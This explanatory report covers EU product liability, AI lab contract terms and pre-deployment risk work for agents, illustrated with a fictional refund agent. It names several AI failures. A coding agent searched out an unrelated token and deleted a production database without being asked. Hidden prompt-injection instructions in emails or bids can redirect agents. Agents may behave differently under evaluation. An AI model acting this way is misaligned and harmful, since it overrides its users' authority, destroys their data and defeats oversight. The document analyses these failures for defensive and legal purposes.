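The lab can be liable as the maker of a defective component. The directive does not mention general-purpose models, but a component can be any intangible item or related digital service connected to a product. That is probably broad enough to cover a model that the agent uses over the internet. If the lab is outside the EU, the claimant may also be able to sue its importer or its authorised representative in the EU. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. If the travel company built its agent on such a model, it alone would be liable for the model's defects.

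When both companies are liable, the claimant can demand the full amount from either. The companies then settle between themselves how to split it. No contract can limit what they owe the injured person, so a liability cap in the lab's terms has no effect on a traveller's claim.

### What a claimant has to prove under the directive

The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Warnings alone do not make an unsafe product safe, so a lab could not rely only on its system card, even if the card stated exactly how often hidden instructions succeed. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm caused by that behaviour.

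An ordinary traveller would find it almost impossible to prove a defect inside a model, so the directive helps claimants obtain evidence. Once the traveller has made the claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The travel company might have to produce the agent's logs and instructions in a form the traveller can understand. The court can restrict who sees trade secrets, but a company that withholds evidence to protect them risks losing the case. The traveller must also disclose relevant evidence if the defendant shows that it needs this to answer the claim. National law decides what companies outside the case must hand over, which gives the traveller a reason to sue the lab as well.

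Courts must also presume a defect in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of damage
- the damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use

Proof that a safety rule was breached will help a claimant more with high-risk systems, which have to meet the AI Act's technical requirements, than with a refund agent, which faces few such rules. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

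### How a lab can defend itself

A component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect in the finished product came from that product's design or from instructions its manufacturer gave the component maker. This will probably be the lab's main defence. If the refund agent deleted files because the travel company had given it unrestricted access to storage, the lab could blame the agent's design. The defence is weaker if the company had told the agent never to delete anything and the model did so anyway.

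Often both explanations will be partly true. Suppose a fraudster's email contains a hidden instruction to delete files, the model follows it, and the storage system does not ask for confirmation. The travel company should have required confirmation, and the model should not have obeyed the email. A court that found defects in both the agent and the model could hold each company liable for the full amount. The fraudster's role would not reduce what the companies owed the victim.

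A lab could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence is hard to maintain for prompt injection, because labs publish how often such attacks succeed. It might work for a new type of failure, except in countries that restrict it.

Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for defects that arise after a product goes on sale. This defence does not cover defects in software, including updates, that the manufacturer still controls. A lab that replaces its model and introduces a defect therefore cannot use this defence by showing that the earlier version was safe.

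The hardest question is how safe the public may expect a general-purpose model to be. The model will sometimes fail, and the company that builds the agent decides how much damage a failure can do. A court could find that a model is defective if 1% of prompt injections succeed against it, or that such a model is acceptable and only an agent built on it without a second check is defective. The directive doesn't set a figure, so courts will have to decide case by case.

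### An underpaid business and a lost photo album

Suppose a small consulting company cancels 30 tickets and is entitled to €400 for each, or €12,000. The refund agent misreads the fare rules and pays €150 per ticket, or €4,500, leaving the company €7,500 short.

In a second case, a traveller keeps an album of 2,000 holiday photos in their account with the travel company. While processing a refund, the agent deletes the album along with the booking. A recovery firm charges the traveller €600 to restore the photos.

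| Route | Consulting company's €7,500 | Traveller's €600 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Strong claim against the travel company | Depends on what the travel company promised about storage |
| Negligence | Difficult, especially against the lab, because the loss is purely financial | Possible against either company, but the traveller must prove carelessness and national law must protect data |
| Responsibility for representatives | Adds little to the contract claim | Helps against the travel company if the court treats the deletion as its own act |
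| EU product liability | No claim | Claim against the travel company, and against the lab if the model was defective |

The consulting company has no product liability claim because only natural persons can claim under the directive. The directive also does not cover purely financial loss, so even a private traveller could not use it to recover an underpaid refund. Product liability law developed to deal with products that injure people or damage their belongings, and it leaves unpaid debts to contract law. The consulting company can prove its contract claim with the fare rules and a bank statement, so it loses little unless the travel company goes bankrupt. In that case it would have almost no chance of recovering the money from the lab.

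The traveller has a claim because the directive covers the destruction of data that people do not use for professional purposes. Deleting an album while processing a refund is probably an obvious malfunction, so the court would presume that the agent was defective. That does not show that the model was defective, since the fault might be in the storage tool. To win against the lab, the traveller would probably need its test results or the agent's logs.

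Small changes in the facts can defeat the claim. If the travel company restored the album from a backup at no charge, the traveller would have no material loss. If the traveller also used the photos for work, the directive would not cover them, although it does cover physical property used for both work and private purposes, such as a laptop. If the agent sent the album to a stranger instead of deleting it, the traveller would have to seek compensation under data protection law, because a privacy breach alone does not count as damage under the directive.

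A traveller with a €600 claim has little reason to sue a lab that may be on another continent when the travel company owes the full amount. The lab becomes worth suing if the travel company cannot pay.

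## How much of the loss can the company hand back to the lab?

After the travel company pays its customers for a failure that began in the lab's model, it will want to recover some of that money from the lab. Its contract with the lab limits its claim to a low amount, and the law rarely overrides such limits between businesses. The company also has to prove that the model, and not its own configuration, caused the loss.

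### What the labs promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which carried no effective date on 23 November 2026, cover companies that build on Claude models. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that outputs are accurate or error-free. The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. Under this contract, a travel company that lets its agent pay out €500 without review has itself judged that the payment needs none.

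The lab never promised accuracy, so a wrong refund does not in itself breach its contract, and the company's claim may fail before any cap on liability applies.

OpenAI promises slightly more in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, where it warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects. If the documentation gave a failure rate for refund agents, a customer could hold OpenAI to it, but documentation that only explains how to use the interface gives an assembler little to rely on. OpenAI also disclaims fitness for a particular use and does not guarantee that it will correct defects.

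All three large labs cap their liability at the fees the customer paid over 12 months. OpenAI has since replaced its 2025 agreement with one dated 1 January 2026. *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), by ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, shows that the new agreement lifts the cap for gross negligence, wilful misconduct, indemnities and the customer's own bills. Anthropic lifts its cap only for indemnities.

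| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | On its site on 23 November 2026 | May 2025; cap checked against January 2026 | Main terms as last changed on 1 June 2026 |
| Promise about performance | None | Services match the documentation | None, as far as the law allows |
| Cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees; $5,000 for free services |
| Lab's indemnity | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
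| Customer's indemnity | Claims about its data or prohibited uses | Claims about its application, its data or breaches of the agreement | Claims about its data, applications or prohibited uses |

Anthropic also excludes whole categories of loss, including lost profits, revenue, goodwill and data, and the cost of buying a substitute service. A company whose agent destroyed its booking records might therefore recover nothing for the records themselves, even if the loss was below the cap.

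The company should save a copy of the terms whenever they change. Google Cloud's change log (2026) lists 11 dates between January and July 2026 on which Google revised the terms for particular services. Google added terms for agentic AI in April 2025. Anthropic can change its terms on 30 days' notice but not retroactively, so the date of an incident may determine which version applies.

### Indemnities in both directions

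An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss. The labs' indemnities cover claims that the model or its output infringes intellectual property. Google Cloud, for example, covers copyright claims about both a model's output and the data Google trained it on. These indemnities don't cover losses from a wrong refund or a leaked customer file.

Even the copyright protection may not cover an agent, because an agent combines a model with other products. Anthropic excludes a claim to the extent that it arises from combining its service with technology or content from elsewhere. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, exclude output that a customer modified or used with other companies' products, and output from customers that switched off or ignored relevant safety features. If the refund agent copies a guidebook passage from the travel company's own database, the company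 probably has to bear the claim itself. If the model reproduced the passage from its training data, the company has a stronger case for protection, but it would have to show where the passage came from.

Customers also indemnify the labs, and their promises cover much more of an agent's ordinary work than the labs' promises do. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, the customer covers third-party claims related to its application. If a traveller sued OpenAI over the refund agent and won, the travel company could have to pay the damages and OpenAI's legal fees, with no cap. Anthropic's customers cover claims related to data they provide, which could include a claim over a leaked customer file. Anthropic loses that protection to the extent the claim arises from its own breach of contract or violation of law.

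This weakens the claim against the lab under the EU's product liability rules. The traveller can still collect from the lab, but the lab may then seek reimbursement from the travel company. The travel company would reply that supplying a defective model violated the law, but the terms don't settle whether it did.

OpenAI's service terms similarly make customers responsible for what its own agents ("dots" and related agentic features) do, including purchases, because customers choose the agents' access, authority and instructions. ConductAtlas recorded this change to the terms on 30 September 2026. It would be strange for OpenAI to accept more responsibility for an agent that another company built.

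The assembler can pass some of these terms to its business customers. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software agreements that bind the customer to Anthropic's terms and repeat its warning not to rely on factual statements without checking them. The travel company could add such a clause if it sold its refund agent to the hotel chain.

### What negotiation changes

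The US government buys on different terms. Under the version that the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, approved on 30 April 2026, the customer does not have to indemnify OpenAI. OpenAI can suspend the service only when the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, not just because the customer broke a policy. If OpenAI discontinues a service the customer has contracted for, it must refund the unused fees.

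The federal template keeps the cap of 12 months' payments, except for fraud and for death and injury caused by negligence. Some of the other concessions reflect federal law more than bargaining power, because agencies generally cannot promise open-ended indemnities. Since the cap remains even in the federal template, a travel company that spends €180,000 a year is unlikely to get it removed.

Very large private customers may get better terms, but their contracts are seldom public. SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026) reports a three-year deal whose terms the companies did not disclose. ServiceNow reportedly made a revenue commitment, which might help a customer negotiate a higher cap.

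### When the law overrides a cap

Anthropic's terms place customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK under Irish law, and a single arbitrator in Dublin decides disputes. Ireland's Sale of Goods and Supply of Services Act 1980 implies a duty of skill and care into service contracts, but lets businesses exclude it by an express term.

German law is much stricter about standard terms, even between businesses. German courts generally refuse to enforce a standard clause that limits liability for gross negligence. They also reject a cap on liability for breach of a central duty if the cap is lower than the typical, foreseeable loss. A travel company in Munich would benefit from those rules, but it has agreed to Irish law, and the EU's Rome I Regulation usually lets businesses choose the law that governs their contract. Germany's ordinary mandatory rules would still apply only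 if everything else relevant to the deal were in Germany, and Anthropic's European company is in Ireland. British customers face a similar obstacle in relying on the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which tests whether many such clauses are reasonable.

The EU's general directive on unfair terms protects only consumers. The EU's Data Act, which began to apply in September 2025, protects businesses, but only against certain data-related terms that another business imposed on them. These include terms on liability for breaching data-related duties, and any such term that limits liability for gross negligence is automatically unfair. If a lab lost a customer's records through gross negligence, the customer could use this rule to challenge a cap like Anthropic's, which has no exception for gross negligence. The rule would not apply to a misread fare, because that does not breach a data-related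 duty.

Anthropic chooses California law for customers elsewhere. That law does not let a company exempt itself from liability for fraud or wilful injury, but an ordinary model failure involves neither.

Rules on unfair terms in business contracts can lead a large supplier to change its terms. In November 2023, Google Cloud revised five sections of its main terms and added a section for Australia to comply with that country's unfair contract terms law, which protects small businesses as well as consumers. The EU has no general equivalent for small businesses.

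### Recovering a share from a jointly liable lab

Recourse is a company's right, after it has paid an injured person, to recover a share of that payment from another company liable for the same damage. The EU product liability directive provides for recourse but leaves the details, including how to divide the loss, to national law.

Suppose the refund agent deletes the photo albums of 2,000 travellers, and the travel company pays each of them €600, or €1.2 million in total. A court finds both the agent and the model defective and holds the lab 30% responsible. The lab's share is €360,000, twice the contractual cap.

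The lab would argue that the cap still applies, because Anthropic's wording extends it to claims in "strict product liability, or otherwise". The directive forbids contracts that limit what an injured person can recover, but has no general rule against limiting claims between the companies. Under the directive, an assembler has no recourse against the maker of a defective software component if the maker was a micro or small enterprise when it put the component on the market and the assembler waived recourse by contract. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

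The travel company could argue that permitting such waivers for small suppliers would be unnecessary if large labs could obtain them too. The lab would answer that national law governs recourse and normally lets businesses divide losses as they like. The lab's argument is probably stronger, but the €180,000 at stake in this example makes the question worth litigating.

The GDPR also lets a company that has fully compensated a victim recover the part for which another company was responsible. A lab that processes customer data on the travel company's behalf is liable only if it broke the GDPR's duties for processors or went against the travel company's lawful instructions. If a hidden instruction makes the model send a file to a stranger, the travel company could argue that the lab's system did not follow the travel company's instructions. The lab would answer that it processed the data as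 agreed and that the travel company's agent sent the file.

Neither right of recourse covers the travel company's own lost sales.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

Jer Crane founded PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The fullest account is Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, published the next day.

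The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered two credentials that did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

To do that, the agent needed an access token, and it found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. According to Crane, Railway gave no warning that the token could also delete storage. The agent sent one command, Railway asked for no confirmation, and the volume was deleted in nine seconds. Railway kept the volume's backups inside the volume itself, so they were deleted too. The newest other copy PocketOS could restore was three months old.

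On Saturday morning, renters arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their reservations. Crane spent the day helping those businesses reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Soon after the deletion, Railway's chief executive had replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible", but more than 30 hours later Railway could not say whether the data was recoverable. It later recovered the data from off-site disaster backups, according to Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups*. The lasting loss was therefore smaller than Crane feared when writing.

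Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and had broken every principle it had been given. This answer is weak evidence, because a model asked to explain a disaster writes a plausible explanation that may not match what produced the command. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* also advises caution about details that came from the chatbot. The command and the deleted volume are much better evidence.

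Four parties could have prevented the loss or made it smaller:

| Layer | What went wrong | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Model: Claude Opus 4.6 | Chose a destructive fix without checking its effect | Asking a person first |
| Coding tool: Cursor | Let the command through | Blocking destructive commands |
| Cloud provider: Railway | Issued an all-powerful token, required no confirmation, and kept backups with the original data | Fixing any one of these |
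| Customer: PocketOS | Left the token where the agent could read it and had no recent independent backup | A separate daily backup |

Crane blames Cursor and Railway most and leaves the model's responsibility for later. Crane had a dispute with both companies and had contacted lawyers, so this is one side's account. Still, the criticism of Railway is convincing, because a tired employee could have made the same mistake with the same token, and a confirmation step that the agent could not complete alone would have stopped either of them. PocketOS also bears some responsibility, since Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups.

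The model's part is harder to assess. It searched for a credential outside its task and used it to delete a cloud volume, which few users would want. But the rule Crane says the model broke prohibits destructive "git commands", which act on a project's code history. A lab's lawyer would point out that deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, and Crane's lawyer would reply that any competent engineer would see what the rule was for.

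Under the usual test of cause, a defendant's failure caused a loss if the loss would not have happened without it. Failures by the model, Cursor, Railway and PocketOS itself could all meet that test, so it does not determine how to divide the loss. If PocketOS bought its access to Claude through Cursor, its contract claim would normally be against Cursor's maker, which would then have to recover from Anthropic under a contract that might exclude liability for lost data.

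### Proving that the model caused the loss

PocketOS at least knew which command had done the damage. With the refund agent, the dispute may be about why the model misread an email, so the company will need its own record of the exact input, the output, every tool call and the model version. The lab may hold the only record of whether its filters ran or a fallback model stepped in. Anthropic's main terms give customers no right to see its records of an incident. OpenAI's 2025 agreement offers customers a copy of its latest security audit once a year, but that would not explain a mistaken refund. An arbitrator can order the lab to produce documents, but only after the company has started a case.

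The company can also try to reproduce the failure. Suppose it runs the same email through its agent several hundred times, and the agent fails in 30% of the runs. With a rival model in the same configuration, the rate is 2%. With the original model in a plain set-up, it is 1%. The company would cite the 2% to blame the model, and the lab would cite the 1% to blame the configuration. Both results are correct, because the failure comes from the combination of model and configuration. The test also requires the old model version, which the lab may have withdrawn.

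Proof is easier when a change in the model affects many requests. Suppose the agent wrongly granted one refund request in a thousand before an update and 1.8 in a thousand afterwards, while the company changed nothing. Over a year of 200,000 requests, the mistakes rise from 200 to 360. The update accounts for 160 of the 360, or 44%, so the company cannot show that it was more likely than not the cause of any single mistaken refund. But the company bore the cost of all 360, so it can claim for the increase without proving what caused each one. At €500 per refund, the 160 extra mistakes come to €80,000.

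After one month of traffic, the company would see about 30 mistakes instead of the 17 it expected, which would already suggest a problem. But to show that the update caused them, the company must have measured its error rate beforehand, kept its instructions, tools and data unchanged, and ruled out a change in the requests, such as questions about a confusing new fare. Even with that proof, the company won't have shown a breach if the lab never promised a particular error rate.

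### No right to a repair or to continued access

A customer that discovers a defect in a model cannot fix the model, but it can rewrite its own instructions, restrict the agent, switch models or report the problem. Anthropic may use such feedback "without obligation to Customer", so a report does not oblige Anthropic to repair the defect. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer can leave if an update materially reduces what the service can do, but it must decide within five business days of OpenAI's notice. Leaving is a poor remedy for a company that has spent months testing an agent on one model.

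A customer can also lose access to the model, which can stop its business even if its agent has made no mistake. The Argentine fintech company Belo, for example, suddenly lost its access to Claude. Anthropic's terms let it suspend a customer if it reasonably believes that the customer, or any one of the customer's users, is breaking its usage rules. It can also suspend access if one of its own suppliers cuts it off, or if serving the customer would become materially more expensive. It promises reasonable efforts to give notice of a suspension but accepts no liability for the consequences. It can also end the contract for any reason on 30 days' notice.

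If the travel company lost access for three days, about 1,640 refund requests would go to staff. At ten minutes each, they would take about 270 hours, and Anthropic would owe nothing for that work. Google's terms give customers more protection against losing access. According to ConductAtlas, Google Cloud can suspend a customer that leaves a policy violation unresolved for 24 hours, but must give 12 months' notice before it discontinues a service.

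EU law makes a planned move away from a cloud provider easier. Under the Data Act, Google Cloud commits to helping customers move their data and applications, normally within 30 days and without switching charges. This commitment is of little use to a company that suddenly loses its model. A second model, already tested with the same tools, would help much more, though the company would have to pay for testing two configurations.

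### A €2.4 million loss

Suppose the refund agent reads an airline's email about a schedule change and cancels 3,000 valid bookings for a holiday weekend. The travel company pays customers an average of €500 each, or €1.5 million in total. Extra staff and rebooking work cost €600,000, and lost sales come to €300,000. The lab admits that a faulty update to its model was the only cause.

Under a cap of one year's fees, the company recovers at most €180,000 of its €2.4 million loss, or 7.5%. It bears the other €2.22 million even though the lab was entirely at fault. The table compares other possible contracts, assuming that the arbitrator treats everything except the lost sales as a direct loss. The lab would dispute that assumption, especially for the compensation.

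| Contract | Most the company recovers | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap of 12 months' fees | €180,000 | 7.5% |
| The same cap, three months after the first payment | €45,000 | 1.9% |
| Cap of five times annual fees | €900,000 | 37.5% |
| Uncapped indemnity for customers' claims; standard cap on the rest | €1,680,000 | 70% |
| No cap, but lost sales still excluded | €2,100,000 | 87.5% |

In practice the lab would admit nothing. If the travel company had a 50% chance of winning the full €180,000 and would spend €60,000 on the case either way, its expected gain would be €30,000, or just over 1% of the loss. Many companies would not sue for that, so a low cap also protects a lab from having to explain what went wrong.

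### Clauses that would move more of the loss

Besides a higher cap or an indemnity for model failures, the travel company could ask for:

- a warranty that the model meets a stated failure rate in a stated set-up, with conditions of use
- a fixed model version, with notice before any change and access to the old version for comparison
- preservation of the lab's records after a reported incident, and a right to see the relevant ones
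- a deadline for investigating reported defects
- no duty to indemnify the lab for claims that its own model caused
- notice and a chance to correct a problem before suspension, except in an emergency

Labs have reasonable objections to some of these. A fixed version could leave a known weakness in place, so a lab would want to be able to make urgent security changes. Records may contain other customers' data or reveal how the filters work, and some customers insist that the lab keep as few records as possible. These objections don't rule out preserving one customer's own records for a few months after an incident.

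The main objection to a higher cap is that the lab doesn't control what the agent is allowed to do, and its price doesn't reflect the possible loss. OpenAI stresses that customers decide what authority an agent has, and Anthropic describes the limits on liability in its terms as "an essential basis of the bargain". A lab that charges 90 cents a request cannot see whether the request could lead to a loss of €5 or €2.4 million. A higher price could cover that risk for a single customer. If the lab faced a 1% chance each year of having to pay the full €2.4 million, the expected cost would be €24,000, or about 13% of the annual fee.

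That calculation fails when many customers use the same model. If one faulty update caused the same loss at 5,000 such companies, the total would be €12 billion, while their combined annual fees would be €900 million. A lab has good reason to refuse unlimited liability for that event. It has much less reason to refuse a warranty that covers only the set-up it tested, caps each customer's claim at a few years' fees, and limits the total for all customers harmed by the same defect.

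## What must the company do before and after the agent goes live?

The travel company can recover little from the lab, so it must protect itself mostly through its own work on the agent. Before launch, it must decide what the system includes, collect the lab's claims, look for hazards, restrict the agent, test it and estimate the remaining risk. A named person then accepts or refuses that risk. After launch, the company monitors the agent and retests it when something changes.

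The law in the EU requires only parts of this for a refund agent. The table compares that agent with the version that screens job applicants, for which the AI Act's duties begin on 2 December 2027.

| Step | Refund agent | Agent that screens applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the boundary and record the configuration | Good practice | Law: technical documentation |
| List the lab's claims and their conditions | Good practice | Law in part: a written agreement with the lab |
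| Identify hazards | Guidance; the GDPR requires an impact assessment if the risk to people is likely to be high | Law: a risk management system |
| Limit tools and permissions | The GDPR requires security that suits the risk; guidance supplies the detail | Law: the same, plus the AI Act's cybersecurity rules |
| Test the whole agent | The GDPR requires regular tests of security measures, but no law requires tests of refund decisions | Law: tests against thresholds set in advance |
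| Estimate and accept the remaining risk | Guidance | Law: the provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable |
| Monitor, report and stop | The GDPR normally requires a report of a data breach within 72 hours | Law: logs, human oversight and reports of serious incidents |
| Test again after changes | Guidance | Law after a substantial modification |

### Two guides to the work

Two non-binding documents from May 2026 supply much of the detail. CoSAI's shared responsibility framework mainly covers who does each task. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, focuses on describing the tasks themselves.

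CoSAI divides an AI system into five layers and lists the evidence that each accountable party should be able to show.

| Layer | In the refund example | Accountable | Examples of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Which refunds the agent may decide | The organisation using the agent | Risk register, training records |
| Information | Customer files, emails, fare rules | That organisation and the model provider | Data protection assessments |
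| Application | Instructions, tools, payment limit | The application developer and the agent platform | Safety tests, tests of the means to stop the agent |
| Platform | Hosting and access controls | The platform provider and the model provider | Security audits, filter settings |
| Model | The lab's model | The model provider | Model card, reports of simulated attacks |

Three layers have two accountable parties, so the company has to apply CoSAI's rule of one party per component to smaller pieces, such as the payment limit. The rule is hardest to apply where a prompt injection enters. CoSAI's example of a chatbot that leaks personal data includes a matrix that assigns accountability for each kind of text reaching the model. On a managed platform, the travel company is accountable for raw input and its own instructions, but accountability for retrieved documents is "shared". A hidden instruction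 in an email could therefore have one accountable party or two, depending on whether the company classifies the email as raw input or a retrieved document. The travel company should accept accountability for both categories, because it alone decides which emails the agent reads.

CoSAI leaves liability to law and contracts. A party accountable for a component has to fix it but does not necessarily have to pay for the damage.

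The six agencies are stricter about which tasks agents should do, advising organisations to use them only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The refund agent opens customer files and pays out money, so a strict reading would rule it out. But the agencies also recommend human approval before an agent deletes critical records, which suggests they expect some agents to have access to such records. Their advice on progressive deployment is easier to follow, since it asks only that an agent start with little autonomy and gain more as evidence accumulates. For the first month, the refund agent could draft decisions while staff make the payments, which would give the company about 16,700 real cases to learn from.

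CoSAI sets no such limit, but it asks for more evidence at higher levels of autonomy. It describes six levels, from agents that only provide information to agents that make decisions across several domains. The refund agent would be at the second-highest level, because it works alone within its domain and people handle only the exceptions.

### Boundary, claims and hazards

The refund agent's boundary should include the mailbox, the injection filter, the fallback model, the payment service, the booking database and the staff who take over difficult requests. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advise customers to document their configurations and to check attestations from their suppliers, and from those suppliers' own suppliers, against the customers' requirements.

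The six agencies go further and recommend that a system contain only components whose risks the owner "fully understands" and accepts. Nobody fully understands a large language model, so a literal reading would exclude all of them. The company can, however, establish which files and bookings the model can access, and how much money.

Next, the company needs to list the lab's claims, with the test set-up and any conditions of use behind each one. It needs a check for every condition and a person to perform it. For instance, if the lab's injection rate holds only with the filter on, somebody could send the agent a harmless marked email every morning and confirm that the filter catches it.

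*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places the argument about the general-purpose model beneath an argument about the whole system, which also covers hazards, monitoring and human oversight. This structure helps the company sort claims about the model by whether they support the argument for its own system. For example, a finding that the model cannot help an expert build a new weapon does not support any part of the argument for a refund agent, so the company can leave it out.

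To find hazards, the agencies recommend a method from safety engineering called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for dangerous actions as well as broken parts. The analyst takes each action and asks what happens if the system fails to perform it, performs it when it should not, performs it at the wrong time, or stops too early or too late. Applied to "pay a refund", the method turns up at least four hazards:

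- a traveller who is owed money receives nothing
- a fraudster receives money
- the agent pays before the airline has confirmed the cancellation
- the payment service responds slowly, and the agent tries again and pays twice

In the last two cases, the agent has read the fare rules correctly. A company that tested only the agent's decisions would miss them.

### Tools and permissions

In one of the agencies' scenarios, which closely resembles the refund agent, a customer support agent checks its permissions only once, at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling tool connected to it, uses the old permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies' remedies include checking authorisation at every request, issuing credentials that expire when the job is done, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges or writing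 to their own logs.

The travel company's most valuable restrictions are in the payment service. The service can refuse to pay anything except a refund to the card that paid for the booking, for no more than the original price, and only once. A hidden instruction then cannot send money to a stranger's account, even if the model obeys it. At worst, a fraudster gets back a non-refundable fare that they paid.

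The booking system can limit the agent's access to one customer's file for the length of one request. It can also refuse any cancellation that the customer did not ask for, which would have prevented the €2.4 million loss in the previous section. The company has to store credentials for other systems where the agent cannot read them, since PocketOS's agent found its powerful token in an unrelated file.

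A daily limit on total payments can still leave room for fraud. If ordinary refunds come to €50,000 a day, the limit has to be higher, perhaps €80,000, and a €10,000 fraud could go unnoticed below it.

### How many tests are enough

Suppose the company runs 300 realistic requests through the finished agent and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The company can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. To rule out 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, because 0.999^3,000 is also about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the number of failure-free trials needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the rate to be ruled out.

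| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure | Mistakes a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 2,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 200 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,500 | 20 |

"95% confidence" means that an agent with exactly that failure rate would pass the test about one time in 20, not that this agent has a 95% chance of being good enough.

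Many good agents fail such a test too. An agent that errs once in 2,000 requests, half the 0.1% target rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a mistake. The company will be tempted to repeat a failed test, but doing so weakens the evidence. With five attempts at the 300-trial test, an agent that fails 1% of the time has a 22% chance of passing at least once. The company should set the number of trials and permitted failures before testing, and use new cases after every repair.

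At 90 cents a request, 3,000 trials cost €2,700 in model fees. If an employee takes five minutes to check each result, the checking takes 250 hours. Using old requests with known outcomes would save much of that time, although the staff who decided those requests also made mistakes.

The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and that conditions stay the same. Lee, Zhu and colleagues single out both assumptions in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). If the company writes 30 emails and rewords each one ten times, it has 300 trials but perhaps only 30 independent ones. In the worst case, where all versions of an email succeed or fail together, 300 successes rule out only failure rates above about 9.5%.

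The company's figure limits the failure rate for ordinary traffic but not for an adaptive attacker, who does not choose emails at random. Suppose one email in 10,000 contains a phrase that always fools the agent. A random sample of 3,000 emails has a 74% chance of missing it. A fraudster who discovers the phrase will put it in every email, and the agent will fail on all of them.

The company needs people to attack the agent for a fixed period, learn from each failed attempt, and record how many attempts each success took. The results indicate how much effort an attack requires, but the company cannot use them to predict how many attacks will succeed next year.

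A model update also invalidates the inference, because the 3,000 trials measured a configuration that no longer exists. The new model may be better, but the old trials are not evidence of that. Finally, the agencies warn that agents may behave differently during an evaluation, so test requests should look like real ones.

### A safety case for evaluating tenders

Lee, Zhu and colleagues also describe a safety case for a real system. In government tenders, two people normally score each supplier's bid independently and then settle their differences. A pilot replaced one of the two scorers with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which received the bid and the scoring rules in its prompt. The team did not train the model on past decisions, because that would have inflated its agreement with human reviewers.

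A bid has no objectively correct score, so the team argued that the new arrangement was at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. On 200 synthetic cases, the inconsistency between a person and GPT-4o was 2.8%, compared with 3.0% between two people. The team had set a limit of 5% and reported, with 95% confidence, that the system stayed below it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the government can safely adopt the system if it keeps monitoring agreement and fairness.

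The team rightly tested the whole arrangement, including the remaining human reviewer, but the numbers are small. If each case counts once, the two arrangements differ by less than half a case. Six inconsistent cases out of 200 would give an exact upper confidence limit of about 5.8%, slightly above the team's threshold, though a measure that averages several scores per case might give a lower one. Both reviewers could also agree and be wrong, for example by overlooking the same forged certificate. The reported measures cover agreement, fairness and the quality of justifications, but not attacks, although a supplier has an obvious motive to hide an instruction in its bid.

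The travel company is in a better position because its fare rules usually give a correct answer. It can still compare the agent's error rate with that of its staff. If staff wrongly grant three requests in a thousand and the agent wrongly grants no more than one, a manager has a good reason to prefer the agent for those decisions.

A safety case can also become paperwork. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, cite the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which exposed the danger of a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety. British nuclear regulators adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale fire, and other industries followed, but Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics' point that robust evidence that it works is lacking. A short record that a manager reads and can reject may be more useful than a long argument that nobody challenges.

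### A risk-acceptance record for the refund agent

The record below is fictional, like the rest of the example.

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Version 14, with a named model and fallback model |
| Permitted use | Refunds up to €500 in the languages tested; staff handle the rest |
| Evidence | 3,000 realistic requests with no mistake; 300 known attacks with no success; one success in five days of expert attacks, which the company has since blocked |
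| Ordinary mistakes | Up to 200 a year, or €100,000, at 95% confidence |
| Attacks | No reliable rate; at most €500 per booking |
| Worst plausible case | The booking system's check fails and the agent cancels 3,000 bookings, at a cost of €2.4 million |
| Recoverable from the lab | At most €180,000 |
| Risk to travellers | Missed trips; exposure of a customer's file |
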